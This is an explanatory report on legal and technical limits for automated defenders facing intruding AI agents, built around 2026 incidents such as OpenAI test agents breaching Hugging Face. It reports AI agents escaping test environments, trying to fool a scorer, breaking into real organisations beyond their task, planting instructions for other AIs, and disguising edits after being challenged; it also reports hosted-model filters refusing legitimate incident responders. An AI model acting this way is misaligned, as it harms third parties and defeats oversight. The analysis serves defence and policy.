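# Limits on what automated defenders may do to intruding AI agents

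## What is an automated defender, and what could it do to an intruding agent?

An automated defender is software that detects intrusions into a computer network and can act on them without a person starting each action. Simple versions, such as antivirus programs that quarantine suspicious files without waiting for approval, are decades old. Now the defender is often an AI agent, and the intruder may be one too. How far the defender may go against such an intruder is partly a technical question and partly a legal one. Blocking the intruder raises few objections. Feeding it false information, examining the machines it comes from or shutting it down goes beyond keeping it out, and can affect people who have done nothing wrong.

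Ordinary software follows steps that its programmers fixed in advance, whereas an AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes. A language model reads the situation, picks an action (run a command, open a web page, send a message), reads the result and picks the next action. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, points out that an agent may choose methods that neither its developer nor its user foresaw. An intruding agent is an AI agent, run by another organisation or person (its operator), that acts on a system without the owner's permission, whether or not anyone intended harm. The agent often works through a machine or account that belongs to a third party, the host, who may not know about it.

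AI agents can break into networks on their own, and tests in 2026 show how fast they have improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a simulated industrial control system. In tests by the US standards agency NIST, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the company network attack once in ten attempts. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a better-protected network, with no deliberately planted way in, in every run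 they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 out of 12 runs for the newer model and 11 out of 11 for the older. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defence team, as Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes. The result therefore doesn't show how the same agents would fare against a defender that responds. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, nevertheless addresses its warning to all organisations.

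An automated defender detects, decides and acts. To detect an intrusion, it collects records of logins, connections and program activity and looks for unusual combinations. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model there sifts these records, and by correlating signals it exposed the July 2026 intrusion, which turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. The defender must then decide whether the pattern is an attack, how certain that judgement is and which response fits. To act, it sends an instruction to a firewall, a login system or a cloud account, though many systems leave this step to staff.

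Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one of the company's models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, during a test. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them was itself an automated defender, a security company's malware scanner. The code ran inside the scanner and sent the security company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up.

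Speed is the main argument for letting a defender act alone. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a study of how to detect attacking agents, expect every stage of an attack to take less time and a single campaign to pursue thousands of targets at once. Defences that wait for human analysis may then stop working. They cite the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 extracted data four times as fast as a year earlier. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes attacks running 47 times faster than human benchmarks, and quotes Google's Royal Hansen as saying that defenders "have to use AI in defense". But the tools Hansen listed find and repair flaws in software. Software that cuts connections needs a further justification, and even more so software that reaches into another network.

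The measured times are also longer than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. Constantin puts the fastest solution of AISI's December test at 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median for the same model at 15.4 hours. An on-call engineer can step in well within that time, but a company whose security staff have gone home for the weekend cannot, and the intruder moved through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend. Once an agent has working credentials, the damage may take only seconds. The case for acting without a person is therefore strongest for quick steps that cut off access, and weaker for anything that could wait for a phone call.

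### Four kinds of intruding agent

Some intruding agents do what their operator wants. A criminal group or a state service picks the target and the agent carries out the attack, as in the 2025 espionage campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a case that researchers discovered in February 2026, in which attackers combined OpenAI's models with Claude to compromise Mexican government bodies and water utilities.

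Other intruding agents have escaped from a test environment. Developers measure a model's hacking ability on networks that they intend to keep sealed. In July 2026, several OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of one of these networks and then broke into Hugging Face. The models' operator had ordered an exercise, but for Hugging Face it was the same as any other break-in.

An agent can also misread its task. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In four of the runs, the made-up target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and the model took credentials and reached a database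 holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but ended its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

Other agents are merely unwelcome, such as a crawler that copies pages against the site owner's wishes or a shopping agent that a shop does not want. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, which customers chose to use on Amazon's site. Amazon alleges that Comet logged in to customers' accounts with credentials they had supplied and kept doing so after Amazon had withdrawn permission. According to Alston & Bird, a court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, which was on hold at the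 end of July 2026 pending an appeal. Some behaviour is harder to classify. In *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Southern (2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms on websites and worked around site restrictions, during tests and in Anthropic's internal use.

The boundaries between these kinds are loose. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on, and in 10 runs the agents acted against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that no agent escaped its test environment, but leaves open whether or when the agent's reasoning treated its targets as real. The agent may have misread its task, or read it correctly and gone beyond it. The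 maintainer refused the code, but could not have known that a government laboratory was behind it.

A defender usually cannot tell which kind of intruding agent it faces. The kinds differ in the operator's purpose and the agent's instructions, which are both in the operator's records. The defender sees only the agent's actions, and these look much alike whatever the purpose, as when an agent guesses a password. Anthropic established what its models had been doing by reading transcripts that no victim could see, and the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Attribution, which means establishing which operator is behind an intrusion, is harder than finding the machine it came through. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from many short-lived sandboxes and ran their control channels over public services. When the company published its account, it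 still did not know which model had attacked it.

Companies now also run many agents of their own, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that an attacking agent can blend in with them. They propose verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, because defenders today have almost no data that identifies agents. Identifiers would help defenders recognize honest shopping agents and known test systems. But a criminal's agent would be very unlikely to present one, and an agent that had escaped from a test might not have one. Until such schemes exist, a defender's first response must be one its owner could justify against any of the four kinds of agent.

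### The range of responses

The possible responses differ in how far they reach beyond the defender's own machines.

| Response | What the defender does | Whose property it affects | Can it be undone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | Records the agent's activity and lets it continue | Its own organisation's | Nothing to undo, but data the agent copies meanwhile is gone |
| Block | Refuses a connection, address or account | Its own organisation's; also shuts out legitimate users of the same address | Yes, within minutes; lost business stays lost |
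| Contain | Isolates machines, revokes credentials | Its own organisation's, including services that staff and customers rely on | Mostly; interrupted work may not come back |
| Deceive | Offers decoys, false data or planted instructions | Its own systems, with effects on the operator's agent | The decoy yes, the agent's later actions no |
| Probe outside | Gathers information from the systems the agent uses | The host's, if it goes beyond public information | No: it cannot take back an entry or a copy |
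| Disrupt outside | Disables machines or connections the agent uses | The host's, and that of anyone sharing the machine | Sometimes; a restart does not restore deleted data |
| Shut down | Stops the agent itself, or gets someone else to | The operator's, through its model provider or host | The account yes, the lost work perhaps not |

Containment means stopping an intruder from spreading or communicating. It is legally simple because it stays inside the defender's own network, but it can still disrupt the defender's services. A stolen credential is usually one that a working service needs, so revoking it also stops that service.

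Deception is harder to classify. A honeypot is a decoy system with no real business purpose, so any visitor to it is suspect. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want honeypots designed for AI agents, mainly to learn how such agents behave. A planted instruction goes further. It is text placed on the defender's own system so that an intruding language-model agent reads it and changes its behaviour. The text stays on the defender's system, but it affects someone else's software, and the agent may then do something elsewhere that the defender did not foresee. Attackers can use the method too. AISI found that in the July incident an agent tried to leave malicious instructions where, by its own reasoning, other AI systems might pick them up and carry them out.

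Counter-probing means gathering information from the systems an intruder uses. It ranges from looking at a public web service, which anyone may do, to entering a machine. Entering a machine is already hack-back, which means entering, altering or disabling a system outside one's own network in response to an attack and without its owner's permission. Computer-crime laws generally forbid private parties to do this. The action listed in the table as "disrupt outside" is also hack-back, unless the owner agrees or a public authority has valid powers. The person affected is often the host. The intruder at Hugging Face ran its control channels over public services, so a strike at those channels would have affected the services' owners first.

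A shutdown reaches furthest of the outside measures, but it can be the least troublesome if the right party does it. When AISI discovered what its agents were doing, it ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. As the operator, it needed nobody's permission. A victim can ask the operator, the model provider or the host to do the same, if it can work out whom to ask. A defender that asks a cloud company to close an account breaks no law, while one that secretly copies a file from that account probably does. The measures in the table are therefore ordered only by reach.

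Much of this range is called "active defence", a term whose meaning varies. It comes from the military, where the US Department of Defense uses it for limited offensive action and counterattack to deny ground to an enemy. In 2011 the department's cyberspace strategy made "more active defenses" one of its five pillars, but William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, told reporters at the launch that retaliation was ineffective because attacks are hard to trace, according to *Lynn: Cyber Strategy's Thrust is Defensive*. New America's *The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security* (2015) separated the term from counterattack, placing active defence in the middle of a five-part scale, between passive defence and intelligence, with offence at the far end. In contrast, the "active cyber defense" described in a University of Reading thesis by Jasper combines resilience inside the network with means to disrupt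 and punish attackers. The NCSC lists "Active Cyber Defence services" among the help it offers to ordinary organisations.

In its broad sense, "active defence" means any defence beyond passive protection, from decoys on one's own network to action on other people's machines. A company that announces a policy of active defence therefore says very little about what it will do unless it specifies which responses the policy allows and on whose property.

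### Authority, referral and escalation

A defender may take any of these steps only if it has the authority, or right, to do so. Authority has three parts, which are easily confused. The law must permit the action. The organisation must have given the defender a mandate that names the action, the systems and the circumstances. The defender must also have technical access, meaning the accounts and keys that make the action possible.

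An automated defender's access often doesn't match its permission to act. Software that can revoke any credential in a company can lock out the whole staff, but no sensible employer authorizes it to do that. A defender that finds the password to an attacker's server in a log file has access to the server but no legal permission to use it. A small firm may have the right to isolate its own database but no tool that can do it at three in the morning. The same distinction applies to the agent in the Perplexity case, where customers' passwords gave it access and the dispute is about whether they also gave it permission.

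Giving an automated defender broad access is dangerous because it may use whatever access it has. In one scenario in Alston & Bird's advisory, a security agent with permission to look for weaknesses in a defined environment gets around access controls and enters third-party systems, becoming an intruding agent itself. The firm advises companies to keep records of each agent's permissions, approvals and activity. These records would also help show whether the defender had exceeded its mandate or the mandate had been too wide.

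Where the mandate ends, the defender should hand the decision to a person. Security teams call this escalation, and the word causes trouble, since students of conflict use it for a conflict that grows in intensity or scope. "The defender escalated" could mean that it woke an engineer or that it attacked a server abroad. Referral is the safer word for passing a decision to a person, which leaves escalation for the growth of a conflict. (Intruders have a use of their own: when Hugging Face writes that the attacker "escalated", it means that the attacker gained wider access to a machine.)

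## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. OpenAI was using a set of exercises named ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out attacks. It meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They wanted to fool the automatic scorer and hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how it worked.

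The three researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public details from their report, but the researchers write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. In its own technical report, OpenAI gives a slightly different motive, which is that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that stealing answers mattered less, because many of the agents were already confident that their task had no answer.

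Hugging Face could not see any of this. It had logs of strange activity on its own machines, but for a week after cutting the agents off, it did not know whose they were.

### The intrusion and the response

The agents took over a machine outside OpenAI on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, on Saturday 11 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They got in by uploading a malicious dataset, which Hugging Face's machines processed like any other upload. In under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together). OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

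Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, covers 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, with a peak on the Saturday. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent the cloud provider a destructive command, it asked for a simulation. That restraint spared Hugging Face some damage, but the agents also collected credentials for its private network, cloud accounts, source code and internal messaging. A defender watching on the Saturday night had no reason to expect an intruder with that access to hold back.

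Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and people carried out most of the response. Hugging Face thanks "the teams across Hugging Face who responded around the clock", and the measures it lists are conventional. Staff cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, closed the flaw, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. As a precaution, they also began replacing other credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. The company took all the technical measures on its own systems, and none required it to know who the intruder was.

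The company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that nobody read the first warnings right away. If so, the weak point that weekend was the delay between detecting the intrusion and acting on it. An automated defender with a narrow mandate might have helped, for example by isolating the first compromised machine before the agents reached the clusters.

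It is hard to tell how much the defenders' response helped end the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of 12 July many of the agents' test runs had simply finished, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly for that reason and partly because the agents had found little about the scorer. Some agents were still using a stolen key to get into the company's source code on 13 July, so the defenders did cut off live access, but the record doesn't show that they beat an intruder at full strength.

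Evidence that replacing the credentials worked came two months later. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by outside researchers, describes how the agents had left stolen keys and other sensitive data on public web pages, hidden in chains of short links that were still online in September. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but not about this collection. It could never have tracked down every copy of its secrets, but it had revoked the keys in July, so they no longer worked for anyone who found them.

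### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face published its disclosure on Thursday 16 July. The company could describe the attack in some detail but could not name the attacker. It guessed that the agents ran either on a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or on an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents ran mainly on an unreleased OpenAI research model and to a lesser extent on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI itself had turned the safeguards off.

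OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day. It writes that it did so as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates this enquiry to 16 July. The intruding agents were OpenAI's own, but there is no sign that OpenAI was hiding anything. It had caught its test agents misbehaving inside its own network earlier in the month, and had tried and failed to contain them, but it had not connected them with a breach at another company.

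On Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving accounts in its research environment. Agents had been attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to the company, these attacks contributed nothing to the Hugging Face intrusion, and it saw no link between the two that day. But the attacks did lead OpenAI to discover its part in the breach, which it would probably have discovered later if the agents had left its own machines alone.

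OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two incidents on Monday 20 July. OpenAI's investigators had found that the agents kept tools and stolen data in an account on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its own intruder had taken them. It also recognized the storage account and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. According to Willison, OpenAI learned from this conversation that it was responsible for the break-in.

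On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that a combination of models, one of them not yet released, had driven the intrusion (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

The two companies worked out who was behind the attack by comparing records. Hugging Face knew which credentials were missing, and OpenAI knew where some of them had turned up. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server, but a server's name in an attack log proves little about who is running the attack. The agents had taken control of that server without OpenAI's permission, so even a defender with excellent forensics might well have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was just another victim.

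Hugging Face benefited from publishing its post before it knew who the attacker was. The post prompted OpenAI's first enquiry, and when OpenAI's investigation found the stolen credentials a few days later, both companies knew of an incident to compare them with. This worked because the operator was a large company with a security team and a reason to own up, whereas a criminal group would have kept quiet.

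Even after 21 July, the public underestimated the size of the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had assumed until late August that only one or two agents were involved. Several hundred agents sharing tools and passwords had looked like a single intruder from inside Hugging Face's network.

### What a counter-strike would have hit

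If Hugging Face had ordered an automated defender to strike back at the source of the attack on Sunday 12 July, the nearest target would have been a workspace on Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers had put an application online that let anyone run code in it without a password. The agents took over this customer's container, a closed-off compartment on a shared machine, and worked from there. They used stolen credentials to enroll it in Hugging Face's private network. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the application belonged to a customer and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

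A strike on the container would therefore have hit a careless customer that knew nothing about the attack. It might have slowed the agents, because they had built shared tools for reaching the internet through that container, but it would not have stopped them. They ran on OpenAI's machines and had other routes out, including free web services for taking screenshots and testing web requests, and they had used a link shortener to create almost a million links.

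The storage account at Organization 1 would also have been a poor target for a defender. It belonged to one of the platform's users, whose password or key had already leaked online, and the agents used it to store files from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence that they had affected anything else at Organization 1. Wiping the account would have destroyed whatever the user kept there, along with the files that helped solve the case when OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials in them a week later.

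Hugging Face likewise rebuilt the 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, according to a passage of its technical timeline quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. If this was the Modal customer's sandbox, as seems likely, a successful strike there could have erased the best record of the attack.

The agents sent commands to the machines they had compromised, and collected the results, through a public dataset hosted on Hugging Face. As the platform's owner, the company could lawfully close that channel. It could also remove the Modal container from its private network by cancelling the credentials that had let it in, and ask Modal to deal with the container. Breaking into the container would probably have been a crime and would have achieved little more than these steps.

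The server that actually led back to the operator was OpenAI's. To disable it, a defender would have had to attack a well-known company's research network based on a name in a log, when the company did not yet know its agents were involved. OpenAI's security staff would then have faced an unexplained intrusion of their own. In fact, OpenAI shut down the agents itself once it understood what they had done.

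### The models that would not help

After cutting off the intruder, Hugging Face needed to know what the intruder had touched. The attack log held more than 17,000 events, too many for people to read quickly, and some were decoys. The responders first gave the log to leading commercial models hosted by other companies. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and, as Hugging Face puts it, the filters cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

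The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Analysis agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from the decoys. Hugging Face estimates that the work took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the attack data and the live credentials in it never left the company.

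Hugging Face concludes that defenders should prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. Four days after the disclosure, Boudier (2026) turned this advice into a guide for corporate security teams, *Be Ready Before the Attack*. Hugging Face can follow the advice more easily than most organisations because it has the hardware and the expertise. It also has an interest in recommending open models, since its business is distributing them. In a comment on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a small organisation without costly servers would be left exposed. Another replied that four desktop machines were enough to run GLM-5.2 for this purpose.

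The company said the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the providers. Later disclosures support that position. OpenAI had removed these filters from the attacking agents for the test, and it maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. Because filters hindered the responders but were absent where they might have stopped the attack, providers have a reason to find some way of recognizing defenders, though attackers could then try to impersonate them.

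The refusal matters more for an automated defender than it did for Hugging Face's staff, who noticed that their requests were failing and found another model. A defender built on a hosted model and running unattended overnight might stop in the middle of an incident, when the evidence looks most like an attack. Its owner needs to know beforehand what it will do if the model refuses, and whether anyone will be alerted.

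### Other test agents that reached real systems

On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own test records and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified the three organisations that its models had broken into. It tried to notify all three on 27 July, but had still not reached one of them when it published its account. The earliest incident dated from April, so for up to three months the victims could not respond, because neither they nor Anthropic knew that anything had happened. Anthropic reports that the models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Ordinary monitoring should have a fair chance of catching such methods, which makes the failure to notice more worrying.

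The security company's malware scanner had run Claude's booby-trapped package, and Claude then used the scanner's stolen credentials to get further into the company's systems. The package registry did better because it could remove the package without knowing who had uploaded it or why, and without access to anyone else's machine.

Meta reported a similar incident in early August. According to CTV News, the company said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third party's service after a misconfiguration gave it internet access during a test. The testing firm, Irregular, had also run the tests in Anthropic's case. In The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, an Irregular spokesperson calls it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" and denies that the model escaped from a sandbox. The News adds a more serious allegation,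 which the news site The Information got from unnamed sources, that the model altered the other company's internal systems. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Meta was still investigating and promised to publish more. The company that the model broke into is unnamed, and its account is missing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. On 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By then the agents had been acting against real people for about three days. AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the test, which involved seven models, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of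 one long effort by one agent, so they shouldn't be read as 19 separate attacks. They don't give a rate for ordinary use either, because AISI had also switched off the developers' filters, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

In this case, some of the targets reacted before the agent's operator did. The maintainer of the open-source project rejected the malicious code, and when someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. Neither of them needed to know that the contributor was an AI agent or who operated it. Afterwards AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users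 it had dealt with. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because the outcome had depended on people being alert and a more capable agent might have got past them.

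## What may a defender do inside its own network?

In the incidents above, the victims that responded acted on their own property. Hugging Face cut off access to its clusters, and PyPI removed a package from its registry. US law gives owners wide freedom to do this. A defender inside its own network is limited mainly because other people depend on the same machines and a hasty response can destroy the record of what happened.

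### From detection to recovery

Two US documents describe the usual order of work, in which responders detect an intrusion, analyse it, contain it, remove the intruder and recover. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, replaced NIST's 2012 guide to incident response. It ties response to the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, and NIST (2025) stresses that all six functions of the framework play a part, including the preparation done beforehand. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote step-by-step playbooks for federal agencies in 2021 and encouraged companies to compare their own practice with them.

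Software already does much of the detecting. Under NIST's framework, organisations should set criteria in advance for declaring an incident. These criteria matter even more for an automated defender than for a human team, because they can determine when it may act. Every software release would meet a criterion as loose as "unusual activity".

Analysis establishes which accounts and machines the intruder has reached. A language model can read the logs quickly, as Hugging Face found, but the intruder wrote some of the entries. Some may be decoys, and some may contain instructions meant for the model, so the defender has to treat log text as evidence and never follow instructions in it. The framework also calls for trustworthy records of the investigation. An automated defender should therefore record every action and the reason for it in a log whose entries it cannot edit.

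Automatic containment is nothing exotic. The examples that NIST publishes alongside its framework include security software that contains an incident automatically, as well as responders who choose the measures by hand. CISA's playbook lists isolating machines, blocking connections and changing passwords and keys. It also warns that an intruder who notices the response may change methods, which is a reason to learn the full extent of a break-in before cutting anything off. Waiting costs more against an agent. At the speed of the Hugging Face intrusion, a team that spent a week quietly mapping the agents would have mapped the loss of everything. (How well containment holds against an agent that adapts is a separate matter.)

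Responders remove the intruder by deleting its tools, closing the flaw it used, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. CISA wants them first to account for every way the intruder could get back in. This is harder when several hundred agents share passwords, because shutting out one leaves the rest inside. Software is well suited to laborious tasks, such as replacing a thousand keys, but it cannot undo a deletion.

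Recovery means restoring service from checked backups, then watching for the intruder's return. It also includes undoing the automated defender's own measures. If the defender blocked forty addresses overnight, someone has to find and lift those blocks unless they expire automatically.

Guidance written specifically for AI incidents adds only a little. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) is mainly about how companies and government share information on incidents involving AI systems. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a preliminary draft of December 2025, is more relevant, with one part on using AI for defence and another on thwarting attacks that use AI. It fits both into the existing framework and proposes no new sequence of steps. Hugging Face's advice to have a capable model ready on one's own machines is more specific than either, and it came out of an actual intrusion.

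### What counts as a defensive measure

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is mainly about sharing data on threats, but as the law firm Hunton points out, it also authorises monitoring and "defensive measures". Section 104 authorises these "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A private organisation may operate a defensive measure on its own systems to protect its rights or property. It may also do so on another organisation's systems with that organisation's written consent, so a security company can run an automated defender for a client.

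The Act defines a defensive measure broadly, as an action, device, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Because the definition includes suspected threats, the defender need not be certain before it acts. The definition excludes any measure that destroys, disables, gives unauthorised access to or substantially harms a system, or the information on it, if the system belongs to someone who has not consented. Revoking a credential is therefore a defensive measure, but breaking into the Modal customer's container would not have been. The exclusion applies even if the defender never leaves its own network, so it would cover a booby-trapped file that wiped the computer of whoever stole it.

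Section 106 bars lawsuits over monitoring and information sharing that follow the Act's rules, but it doesn't mention defensive measures. Another provision leaves existing contracts and terms of service intact. A company whose automated defender wrongly locks out a paying customer may therefore owe that customer compensation, even though federal law authorizes the company to defend itself.

The Act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Congress had given it ten years, and it first expired on 30 September 2025. A spending law of February 2026 revived it retroactively for a year (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), and another stopgap then extended it to that date in December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed through 2035 (DiMolfetta,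 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill* that on 8 December the House introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again. The Act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years, and Senator Rand Paul is prominent among its opponents.

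A lapse of Section 104 would not make it a crime to block an intruder. Owners could disconnect their own machines without anyone's permission before 2015, and they still can. Monitoring would carry more legal risk, because companies would again have to rely on the exceptions in older wiretapping law. A company that wants its automated defender to work the same way whether or not Section 104 is in force should give it a mandate that would be lawful without that section.

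### Customers, tenants and staff

The most obvious harm a defender can do inside its own network is to cause an outage. The intruder may be using the same database as the customers, and disconnecting the database cuts off both. CISA's playbook tells responders to weigh the effect on operations before they choose a measure. For an automated defender, somebody has to assess that effect in advance for each system, because software with access only to security logs cannot determine that a particular server schedules surgeries at a hospital.

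Intruders are harder to deal with on shared machines, where a cloud company or a platform like Hugging Face runs work for many customers, called tenants. Isolating a server interrupts every tenant on it, and opening a tenant's container to look for the intruder may expose trade secrets or medical records. Section 104 is unclear on whether a provider may destroy a tenant's data on a machine the provider owns, since the exclusion seems to depend on who owns the system. The provider's contract with the tenant will usually settle more than the Act does, so a provider that plans to let software suspend workloads should say so in the contract.

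The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the content of other people's communications, except with consent or when a communications provider is protecting its own rights or property. Section 104 of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act overrides such limits only for monitoring with a cybersecurity purpose, so a manager could not rely on it to check the same logs for when staff arrive at work. Before a company shares threat data under that Act, it must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. In the European Union, data protection law allows companies to process personal data for network security, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. These rules are harder to follow when an automated defender uses a hosted model, because it may send staff emails and customer records to another company with each query. Hugging Face avoided this problem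 by running its model in-house.

### Fast containment and lost evidence

A machine that an intruder has used may hold evidence in its working memory, such as the intruder's keys and running programs, that disappears when the machine loses power. Brezinski and Killalea's *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (2002), an internet standards document, therefore advises responders to collect the most short-lived evidence first and not to shut the machine down until they have finished. It also warns that disconnecting the machine from the network can be risky, because some intruders leave a program that wipes the evidence when it detects the disconnection.

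Separating containment from removal lets a defender act quickly with less loss of evidence. Revoking a credential leaves the compromised machine untouched. Disconnecting the machine from the network takes seconds and usually preserves its memory, so the defender can copy the memory and disk while the intruder is locked out. The defender can wipe and rebuild the machine once the copies are safe. Rebuilding it immediately after detection adds little protection and loses the defender's best chance of learning how the intruder got in, and the rebuilt machine may still have the same flaw.

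Many cloud systems run software in short-lived containers and automatically replace any container that stops responding. Isolating a container may make it look broken, in which case the management software deletes it, along with any evidence it holds. An automated defender needs a way to exempt an isolated container from replacement.

Even with good tools, a defender must sometimes choose between stopping an intruder and gathering evidence. Letting the intruder continue may reveal other stolen accounts, but the intruder may copy more data in the meantime. When the data is valuable, cutting access first is usually right, because a gap in the evidence does less harm than a stolen customer database. Surviving records can still be very useful. For example, stolen Hugging Face credentials in a storage account led OpenAI to its own agents. US judges can also penalise a party that failed to take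 reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it could foresee a lawsuit.

### The agent that is unwelcome but not hostile

Section 104 is a weak basis for acting against a shopping agent that merely breaks a shop's rules, because the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. The shop can still block the agent because it owns the site. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows what help the shop can expect from a court if the agent keeps coming back.

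Kaba (2025), Amazon's lawyer, set out the company's side in *Demand to Cease and Desist*. Perplexity's Comet browser presented itself as an ordinary Google Chrome browser. In August 2025 Amazon told Perplexity that agents must identify themselves, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then put up a technical barrier. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version of Comet that got around it. Amazon gave further warnings, sent the letter of 31 October and sued in November.

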